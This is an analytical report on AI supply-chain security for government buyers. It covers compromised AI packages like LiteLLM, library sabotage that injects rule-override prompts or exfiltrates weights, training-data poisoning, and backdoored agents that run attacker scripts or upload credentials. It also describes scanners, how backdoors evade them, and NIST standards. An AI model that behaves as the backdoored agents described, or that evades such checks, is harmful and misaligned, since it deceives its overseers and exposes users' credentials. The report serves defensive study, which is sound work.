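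On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official package for building AI agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, an analysis by a security vendor, found that both versions ran a program to steal credentials whenever Python started on the machine, even to run something unrelated. The program looked for credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for GitHub, where developers store and build code. The versions were available for about 45 minutes. The package is downloaded about 190,000 times a month, or around 200 times in an average 45 minutes. That is few, but many downloads come from automated build systems, which hold the credentials for everything they build.

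A month earlier, attackers had compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets an organisation's programs reach many companies' models through one interface. Such a gateway is an attractive target because it holds the access keys for all those models. Jensen and Wang (2026), who both work at the company behind LiteLLM, give an unusually frank account of the attack in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

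On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October an intruder used it to enter the platform and took a GitHub token (a stored credential) belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The intruder then used the owner's access to collect two engineers' tokens.

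The intruder then tried to make LiteLLM's release system build from a malicious repository. When they could not get the change approved, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to allow more frequent releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The intruder had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang add that the owner's token would have let the intruder remove the rule anyway, though that would have been easier to notice.

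The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it more than an hour later, had it frozen on PyPI by 13:23, and removed the last ready-to-run copies from other registries by 14:20. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that this version's code, too, ran every time Python started. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, draws on that analysis to list what the malware collected, including cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, and model providers' keys from LiteLLM's database.

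This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In the first, on 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM traced the likely entry point to Trivy, a security scanner used in its build process. Attackers had tampered with Trivy five days earlier, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. The LiteLLM attack was discovered partly because of a mistake in the malicious code. It started a new Python process, which ran the code again and started another, until one developer's computer ran out of memory and he looked for the cause. LiteLLM says the versions were live for about 40 minutes, but according to an NHS Digital alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), PyPI quarantined them almost three hours after the first upload.

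In between, in May, a campaign that compromised more than 170 JavaScript packages also produced a malicious version of mistralai, the package for using Mistral's models. LiteLLM was unaffected, which it attributed to contacting Mistral's service directly rather than through the package. These attacks did not depend on how a model works. The attackers wanted credentials, and AI packages tend to run on systems that hold valuable ones.

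### Reusing abandoned names

Programs usually load a model from a hub by its account name and model name. If the owner renames or deletes the account, the old name may become available, and existing programs will still use it. Whoever registers the name can then supply a different model to all of those programs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Noy, who called this "AI-Jacking" and showed that attackers could re-register names that had belonged to legitimate models on Hugging Face.

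The victim in this case makes no mistake at the time of the attack, since the program may have worked for years without changes. Code repositories have the same problem, and the same defence works there. A developer can record a fingerprint computed from the file's contents and have the program refuse any file that doesn't match. A component list that contains only the model's name would not help, because the attack leaves the name unchanged.

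### Tools, plug-ins and skills for agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through connected tools. A plug-in typically packages one or more of these tools. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent reads for a certain kind of task. A malicious tool can run harmful code, just as any malicious package can. It can also do harm with text alone, through prompt injection, so a scanner that looks for dangerous functions will not detect the attack.

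Agents also need credentials, and LiteLLM's Agent Platform is a well-documented example of how that goes wrong. The platform let agents propose changes to the company's code, which required permission to submit proposals to certain repositories. Jensen and Wang report that the platform instead held a token from the organisation owner's personal account, with no limits on its use. GitHub issues such tokens after the user has passed multi-factor authentication, so the intruder never had to pass it. The platform was not malicious, and its code may have had no flaws, but it gave anyone who got into it far more access than its agents needed.

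Security teams' standard rule for this is to give each program only the permissions its job requires. Applying the rule to agents is harder because people choose them for open-ended work and cannot easily say in advance which permissions the agents will need. An SBOM would not reveal the problem, because it could list the platform and every library in it without mentioning the owner's token.

### Library changes that weaken a model

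All of the malicious packages above did things that security software checks for, such as reading password files or contacting an unknown server. At the 2025 MLSys conference, Gao and colleagues showed that an attacker can harm a model through a library without doing any of these things.

Malicious packages exploit the fact that all the packages in a Python program share the same memory, so any of them can replace another's functions or change its variables. Even a small library for displaying progress bars can alter the framework that runs the model. Machine-learning packages also depend on many other libraries. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Transformers, Hugging Face's main package, against 14 for requests, a popular package for fetching web pages.

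Their proofs of concept include these changes:

- One replaces the function that runs an image classifier, so that a few pixels with particular values produce an answer of the attacker's choice.
- Another adds a sentence to every prompt after the product has checked the user's input, telling a chatbot to ignore its rules whenever it sees a secret word.
- A third swaps the method for shrinking images for a less secure one, which makes the model vulnerable to images that look different once shrunk. The developer's own code still names the secure method.
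- A fourth hides the model's weights in the images it generates. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels can carry 24 kilobytes, so stealing one gigabyte would take about 40,000 pictures.

Other changes disable defences, for instance by intercepting the requests that a product sends to a separate prompt-screening service. The researchers describe a hypothetical attack, and the attacker would first have to get the code into a library. But the XZ Utils attacker managed to get malicious code into a library, and so did whoever compromised a PyTorch dependency in 2022.

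Gao and colleagues also examined whether the maintainers of these libraries watch for such attacks, using language models to sort 549,635 discussions and proposed changes from the 50 most popular deep-learning projects on GitHub. Only 1.4% of PyTorch's and 1.8% of TensorFlow's touched on any supply-chain safeguard. The true shares are probably a little lower, since a manual check found that about a fifth of the items the method picked out were irrelevant. Fifty popular Linux projects did about as badly, so machine-learning developers are not unusually careless, though they have more to protect. In two cases, contributors asked PyTorch's maintainers to remove optional dependencies to reduce supply-chain risk, and the maintainers declined because they saw little value in it.

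### How far existing checks reach

Existing security measures work against compromised packages without being adapted for AI. The March versions of LiteLLM have a record in OSV (2026), a public database of flawed packages, so a tool that compares an agency's component list with the database will find them. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected in March because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions. Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out all five malicious versions of LiteLLM and agent-framework. However, this rule also delays urgent fixes and relies on someone else installing the release first and noticing the problem.

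Checks on the supplier are less effective. LiteLLM's own system built and signed the October release, so a customer who verified the signature would have accepted it. A supplier in the same position could also truthfully have attested that it used multi-factor authentication, as the 2021 executive order called for, while leaving an unlimited token on an experimental server. LiteLLM had also tightened its security after March.

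Model files need a small extension of existing practice. An agency's contract could require safetensors wherever the model allows it, and its engineers could open any remaining pickle file only with a restricted loader or on an isolated machine that holds no credentials. An engineer can check compliance in minutes. But the agency has to know the file is there, and an inventory that covers only code packages may omit it. Adding model files and their fingerprints to the inventory would also deal with reused names.

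The sabotage that Gao and colleagues describe would mostly escape detection. They propose examining the source code of every dependency for attempts to alter other packages, and having an expert in attacks on models judge what any such change would do. An ordinary reviewer could read the line that swaps one image-shrinking method for another and see nothing wrong. They think checking the code while it runs would not be enough, and any such check would share its memory with the package it was checking.

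## Poisoned training data and backdoored model weights

Anyone who controls part of a model's training data, or the training run itself, can train the model to misbehave, even if all of its code is sound and its file is in a safe format. Ordinary software has no close counterpart to this. A reviewer who suspects a software library can look for the bad line of code, but this kind of sabotage changes only the model's weights, so there is no such line to find.

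### What a backdoor is

Attackers who want to stay hidden plant a backdoor, since a model that misbehaved all the time would fail its first test. A backdoored model gives its normal answer to an ordinary input x. If someone adds a trigger T to the same input, it gives the answer the attacker chose. The trigger may be a phrase, a date or a small mark on an image. Language models pick their words partly at random, so Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, define a backdoor by probabilities:

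P(y | x) = A(y | x) if x contains T, and N(y | x) otherwise.

P(y | x) is the probability that the model responds to x with y, N is its normal behaviour, and A is the behaviour the attacker trained into it.

Researchers usually report a backdoored model's clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary inputs it handles correctly, and its attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which it does what the attacker wants. The attacker wants both to be close to 100%. A buyer's acceptance test normally measures only clean accuracy, so a model with an effective backdoor passes it.

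NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025) is the federal catalogue of attacks on models. It sorts the attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Three capabilities matter most for a supply chain. An attacker who controls some of the training data can poison it. One who controls the weights, as the supplier of a base model does, can alter the model directly. One who controls the source code can tamper with the training algorithm, including its random number generator. The catalogue omits ordinary attacks on the machines that run models, which Dempsey and Grotto had wanted it to cover. It also warns that many defences are used because they appear to work in practice, not because they have been proven secure.

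Backdoors in modern machine learning go back to BadNets, a 2017 paper in which Tianyu Gu and colleagues planted them in image classifiers. Their scenario was a customer who pays a dishonest contractor to train a model. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that an outsider could poison the training data cheaply. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of those addresses and change the content there. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, which many developers train on. Carlini and colleagues estimated that up to 6.5% of its text could be manipulated. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training set. The threat to large models therefore depended on how much poisoned data an attack would need.

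### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to state that amount as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Even that small a share of a large model's training data would be a huge volume of text, and the attack would get harder as models grew. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the share hardly matters.

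Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model saw about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The largest model therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest.

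The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

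The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not work on any of them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

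Smaller experiments showed the same pattern with other behaviours. In one, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In another, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

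The finding is strong for what the team tested, but a model that outputs gibberish when triggered is more a nuisance than a threat. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The team also measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Commercial developers then do post-training, which turns the model into a useful assistant and might remove the backdoor. The German-switching backdoor slowly weakened when the team trained the model further on clean data.

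An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text posted as comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible with automated tools. However, some developers now use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. This removed gibberish-style poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

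### Larger attacks and harmful behaviour

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both open questions, about harm and post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used three stages of clean post-training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change the script at any time, so a single backdoor could serve many purposes.

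The most effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which might easily occur on Anthropic's own computers. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. The rate was low right after pretraining, rose during the first stage of post-training, when the model learned the format of an agent's conversations, and barely changed in the two later stages. The agents never issued the command on the main set of ordinary test prompts. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean models.

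The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned data. Sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command worked only 3.2% of the time. The successful version used documents, such as a note attached to a code change, that mentioned in passing that this kind of path calls for this command. Such documents look like normal technical writing, so they are hard for a filter to detect.

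These results don't show that 250 poisoned documents are enough to cause dangerous behaviour. A poisoned share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. The smallest number the team tried was 2,500, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, and the agent then ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. That rate comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poisoned data produced a lower rate of 0.8%. All the models also trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share. It does show that a harmful backdoor can survive post-training, which Souly and colleagues had left open.

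Studies of fine-tuning support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but with a higher threshold. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest publisher and fine-tuned agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however few clean ones there were. To keep the backdoor hidden, the poisoned examples also had to be fewer than the clean ones, since models trained on more poisoned than clean data tended to misbehave without the trigger. A publisher can easily meet both conditions, because a malicious model builder can poison as much of the data as it likes, while an outsider has to keep the share small (*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026).

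The evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion one. Graf and colleagues, who poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, found the opposite after post-training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. They used no trigger, so post-training may have acted on the bias directly. Nobody has published a test on models of the size that agencies are likely to buy as hosted services.

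### Inheritance through fine-tuning

When a contractor fine-tunes a base model on past benefit claims, the new training may not overwrite a backdoor. If none of the claims contains the trigger, the training does not directly correct how the model responds to it.

The backdoor may still weaken as a side effect, because the same weights serve many purposes. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes this with a first-order approximation. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output. Let G be the gradient of L, the direction in which it rises fastest, and g the gradient of the loss on the clean examples. A fine-tuning step of size η moves the weights by −ηg and so changes the backdoor loss by about −η(g · G). Clean training therefore strengthens the backdoor if g and G point in broadly similar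 directions and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. If it weakens, whether any of it survives depends on how strong it was at the start. Before releasing the model, an attacker can try to make the backdoor stronger and to align the two gradients.

The measured results fit this account. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for one built on a clean base, so the contractor would not have noticed the backdoor from the model's accuracy. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports 99% to 100% persistence for its own backdoor, which was designed to survive fine-tuning.

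Some backdoors stay dormant until the customer fine-tunes the model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents one for image models and cites several earlier designs. A test of the base model on delivery might miss such a backdoor, so the contractor would have to test the fine-tuned version too.

Developers can sometimes remove backdoors from a model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that, in one 8-billion-parameter model, training away a known backdoor also removed a second, related one introduced during pretraining. This could eventually let developers remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but so far it works only between some kinds of backdoor.

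### Scanners for open-weight models

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, is among the most practical attempts to find backdoors without knowing the trigger or what it does. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. It first prompts the model with the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. It then looks for strings that recur in those outputs and tries each one as a trigger. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from usual, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

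According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Two other recent scanners raised more false alarms, one tested on eight language models (*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026) and the other on small add-ons for image generators (*TokenScanner*, 2026).

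| Scanner | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5, as "suspicious" |
| *TokenScanner* | 96.55% | 10.95% |

The Microsoft figures are encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, which would make the scanner unusable on a hub with millions of models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also reports that the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. It is less reliable for open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code, which is closer to what a spy would want. The scanner also needs the weights, so a customer of a hosted model cannot use it.

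The assumption about memorisation may not always hold either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for leaked poisoned data in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised any. They instead train a clean reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models differ. Prompts close to the trigger tended to rank high. An expert can use the ranking to choose which prompts to investigate, but it does not give an agency a verdict on whether to accept or reject a model.

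Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the model. The models were small, with a few hundred million parameters, and the method did worse on backdoors that Khilar trained to evade it. A real attacker can also download a published scanner and train backdoors to evade it.

Broader tests are less encouraging than the results that scanners' developers report. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor built to evade detection, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The techniques were more likely to find jailbreaks, which also work on clean models. Even knowing what a backdoor did, Qin, Hua and colleagues could identify the situation that triggered it only in toy examples, not in more realistic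 settings.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem, because some backdoors are undetectable in theory. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves this for certain models, using two main constructions that make different assumptions.

The first applies to any model but hides the backdoor only from someone who can query the model but not examine its weights. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message and others can check the signature but not forge it. The model misbehaves only when the input contains a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge one to set off the backdoor, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

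The second hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain algorithms that pass the data through a random transformation and then learn from the result. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data, but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. Telling these numbers apart from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof doesn't cover today's large language models, so it doesn't show that backdoors in them can never be detected.

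*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on attackers. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark each input as triggered or not. The model then has to learn the trigger rule from those examples through normal training. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker and defender both succeeded with the simple rule, and neither succeeded with the cryptographically hard one.

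The proof offers a buyer only modest reassurance. It concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, and a buyer who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has no examples. It also doesn't apply to a supplier who edits the weights directly or manipulates the randomness of training. A dishonest supplier can therefore hide a backdoor better than an outsider who poisons web pages, and suppliers are the ones federal purchasing rules can reach.

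### Evidence about how a model was made

A clean scan of the delivered weights therefore cannot replace evidence about how the supplier made them. An agency needs to know which base model the supplier started from, where the data came from, how the training ran and who could change any of this. This evidence matters even more for a hosted model, because the agency has no weights to scan.

The same evidence makes inspection more effective. Pallakonda and colleagues could detect their backdoor by comparing the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe, but this requires the original base model and the recipe. The second construction by Goldwasser and co-authors depends on the supplier choosing the random numbers used in training. A record of those numbers would also prevent this attack, if the supplier could show that it had not chosen them itself.

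Records also have limits, because a developer could truthfully state that its data came from a public web crawl without knowing that someone had poisoned the crawl. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly every poisoned document to be safe. They recommend preferring trusted sources, but consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, for instance by restricting its permissions or requiring a person to approve risky commands.

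Such a check doesn't depend on knowing the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each action before an agent takes it and has a second model review those that look dangerous. It caught every attempt to upload credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions, though all the malicious actions in the test used the same command. Such a monitor would help much less with the benefits system, where a backdoor could make the model reject certain valid claims and each rejection would look like an ordinary decision.

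## Secure development standards for AI models

Neither scans nor acceptance tests can rule out a backdoor, so a buyer also has to know how the supplier built the model. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is the government's main description of a careful development process. Suppliers have worked from *SSDF Version 1.1* since February 2022. In July 2024 NIST added a supplement for AI, SP 800-218A, which is the closest the government has come to meeting Dempsey and Grotto's request that NIST's guidance mention AI explicitly.

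### How the SSDF works

The framework has four groups of practices:

- Prepare the Organization (PO): get people, processes and tools ready for secure development.
- Protect the Software (PS): keep every component safe from tampering and unauthorised access.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW): release software with as few vulnerabilities as possible.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV): find the flaws that remain, deal with them and prevent similar ones.

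Each practice has one or more tasks, and each task comes with examples and references. The practice numbered PS.1 shows the pattern, here as it appears in the draft revision by Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Practice PS.1 | Protect all forms of code from unauthorised access and tampering |
| Task PS.1.1 | Store code so that only authorised people, tools and services can reach it |
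| One of six examples | Have the code's owner review and approve every change that others make |
| References | Matching entries in other standards |

A supplier decides which practices apply to its product based on risk, cost and feasibility, and adds them to its existing software development process. None of the examples is compulsory. The supplier must also define terms such as "well-secured" and "qualified person" itself.

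Under PO.1.3, a supplier tells the companies that sell it components what security it expects, and it may require them to attest that they comply and to provide provenance data. Under PO.3.3, the supplier sets up its tools to produce artifacts, such as an audit trail of who approved each change. If a customer uses the software as a cloud service, the customer and provider should agree on who performs each task and how the provider will attest to the tasks it performs.

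This flexibility lets small and very large firms use the same framework, but it also makes compliance hard to judge. Two suppliers can truthfully say they follow the SSDF while doing quite different things. This difficulty was a large part of the problem with the federal attestation form, which CISA based on the framework.

### What SP 800-218A adds

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, required NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. The companion, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), has 48 tasks. Of these, 42 come from SSDF 1.1 and six are new, and 38 include advice specific to AI.

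The advice is of three types. A recommendation is something developers should do, a consideration is something they should think about doing, and a note only gives information. Each task also has a suggested priority of high, medium or low.

NIST wrote the supplement for companies that train models, companies that build products on them, and buyers. In the benefits example, the company that trained the base model, the contractor that fine-tuned it, and the agency would all use it. The most important change is to PS.1, which now covers "code and data" instead of code alone.

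Under PS.1.3, a new high-priority task, developers should protect model weights from unauthorised access and modification. They should store the weights apart from the training data, monitor them continuously and give each person as little access as possible. They should add other measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by several people, or machines with no network connection. Elsewhere, Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to the weights. Developers of open-weight models don't need to keep the weights secret, but they still have to prevent tampering.

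NIST does not list the evidence that would show a developer had done this. Access logs and approval records would be a good start. The developer could also record the file's cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, when training ends. If the delivered file has the same hash, that is strong evidence that nobody has changed it since, but it would not reveal a backdoor added before the hash was recorded.

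Under PW.3, a new practice on data integrity, developers should check data for signs of poisoning, tampering and bias before using it for training, testing or fine-tuning, and deal with any problems they find. Booth and colleagues suggest methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, along with human review. As evidence, developers would record the dataset's exact version, the checks they ran, what those checks flagged and any data they removed.

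This task is much harder to perform well than to document. NIST does not set an acceptable error rate or say which methods are good enough. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A developer could run an anomaly detector, delete everything it flagged and truthfully report that it had done the task, even if the detector missed all 250. The check is probably most useful for catching clumsy attacks and later changes to a dataset that was clean when the developer chose it.

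**Recording provenance.** Developers should track the origin of all their data, when known, and document which data have no known origin (PW.3.2). They should also track the origins of the model, including the libraries and training pipelines that produced it (PS.3.2). The list of data with no known origin may be the most useful part for a buyer, since it shows where the supplier cannot rule out an untrustworthy source.

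However, the buyer may never see that list. Disclosing the provenance of training data is only a "consideration" in SP 800-218A, so a developer could withhold the list and still claim to follow the guidance.

SP 800-218A extends SSDF 1.1's task of verifying acquired components (PW.4.4) to existing models, datasets and the small add-on layers that adapt a model to a new use. A developer should verify their integrity, provenance and security, then scan and thoroughly test them before use. This makes the contractor in the benefits example responsible for examining the base model it downloaded, even if the government has no contract with the model's publisher.

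The contractor could easily compare hashes and check the file for executable code, but it could verify provenance only as far as the publisher had disclosed it. Another high-priority task, PW.7.2, is to scan all models for backdoors, which nobody can yet do reliably. A supplier's records would look much the same whether it ran a poor scanner or the best available, so an agency should ask which scanner the supplier used and what kinds of backdoor it can detect.

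Booth and colleagues also adapted the SSDF's advice on fixing flaws. They recommend that developers consider the time and expense of rebuilding a model, and set criteria in advance for when to stop using it or return to an earlier version. Developers should also consider how they would keep operating without the model. This is a sensible response to Dempsey and Grotto's point that many weaknesses in models have no known fix. For a benefits agency, it could mean keeping enough trained staff to process claims by hand for a while.

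### Whether a good process produces a sound model

The main objection to process standards is that meeting one does not prove that a model is sound. A developer can complete every task in the standard and still release a model with a backdoor.

The same is true of ordinary software, but its buyers have better ways to check the result. A reviewer can read the source code. With a reproducible build, one of the SSDF's examples, anyone with the source code can rebuild the program and confirm that it matches the one the supplier delivered. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that models are different. The usual methods suit the code that defines a model's structure, but the final weights exist only after training, and developers struggle to track everything that goes into training. Booth and colleagues advise developers to apply secure practices as far as they can and document what those practices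 do not cover.

Process evidence is still worth having, although the objection is right about what it can prove. Access controls and matching hashes rule out some kinds of attack, such as someone swapping the file after training.

The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026 supports both sides. SP 800-218A recommends that developers watch their systems for exposed passwords and keys, and limit access to what each task needs. If LiteLLM had limited the access of the token on its agent platform, the intruder could have done far less. But the company noticed its leaked master key, so it could have truthfully stated that it looked for exposed keys.

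There is little evidence on how much difference the standards make overall. NIST writes that following the practices "should help" reduce vulnerabilities, which is an expectation, not a measurement. A good study would be hard to design because each supplier chooses its own version of the SSDF, and careful suppliers, who look harder for flaws, may report more of them.

Adoption figures are scarce too, and there seems to be no public count of developers that follow SP 800-218A. CISA's separate Secure by Design campaign persuaded hundreds of companies to pledge to build safer products, according to *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but the number of pledges does not show whether the companies kept them.

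Outsiders can observe a few of the practices directly. SP 800-218A recommends that developers include AI vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies, but few of the vendors that Piao and colleagues examined in 2025 mentioned AI risks in theirs. SP 800-218A also suggests safer file formats, but Qin and colleagues still found pickle files in some recent, popular model repositories. These findings don't explain why a vendor did or didn't adopt a practice, but they suggest that the disclosure advice in particular is not widely followed.

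### How far NIST met the 2021 request

Dempsey and Grotto had asked NIST to mention AI vulnerabilities specifically in its supply-chain guidance. SP 800-218A goes much further. Developers are to consider data poisoning, theft of weights and hostile prompts when they assess a product's risks, and the supplement includes tasks for addressing several of these threats.

The supplement covers only generative AI and dual-use foundation models, whereas the 2021 proposal was about machine learning in general. It would exclude the Cylance antivirus model and a simple statistical model that scores benefit claims. Most of the tasks would suit such models, but a supplier could fairly reply that NIST had not written them for its product. The supplement also leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems, and all risks other than cybersecurity.

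NIST met most of the request, at least for generative AI, but its guidance also has little legal force. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, although NIST still listed SP 800-218A as final in March 2026. Dempsey and Grotto had expected NIST's guidance to reach suppliers through contract terms. The purchasing rule was never issued, and since January 2026 agencies have been free to decide whether to ask for attestations.

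### SSDF 1.2 and the unfinished AI guidance

NIST released the draft of SSDF 1.2 on 17 December 2025 in response to Trump's Executive Order 14306. It adds practices for continuous improvement (PO.6) and reliable updates (PS.4). In April 2026, the draft was still the latest item on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* project page.

PS.4 could matter a good deal for hosted models. Under PS.4, suppliers should test updates thoroughly, release them in stages, let customers return to an earlier version and preferably let customers control when updates happen. A provider that replaced the model behind an agency's service without notice would fall short of this practice.

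However, the draft does not bring SP 800-218A into the main framework. PS.1 still protects only code, and the reference list omits the AI supplement. Booth and colleagues state that the SSDF suits any software development, whatever the technology, which is close to the general statement that Dempsey and Grotto wanted. But a developer who reads only the SSDF could miss the advice on weights and training data. NIST could largely solve this by including a cross-reference to the supplement in the final version.

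Two other projects concern organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. The first is a set of overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which agencies already apply to their own systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes overlays for five cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The predictive AI overlay would help with the simpler models that SP 800-218A leaves out.

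The developers' overlay is the most relevant to suppliers. It could link the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A, though NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) makes that mapping dependent on resources. By early December 2026, the overlay project's page offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026.

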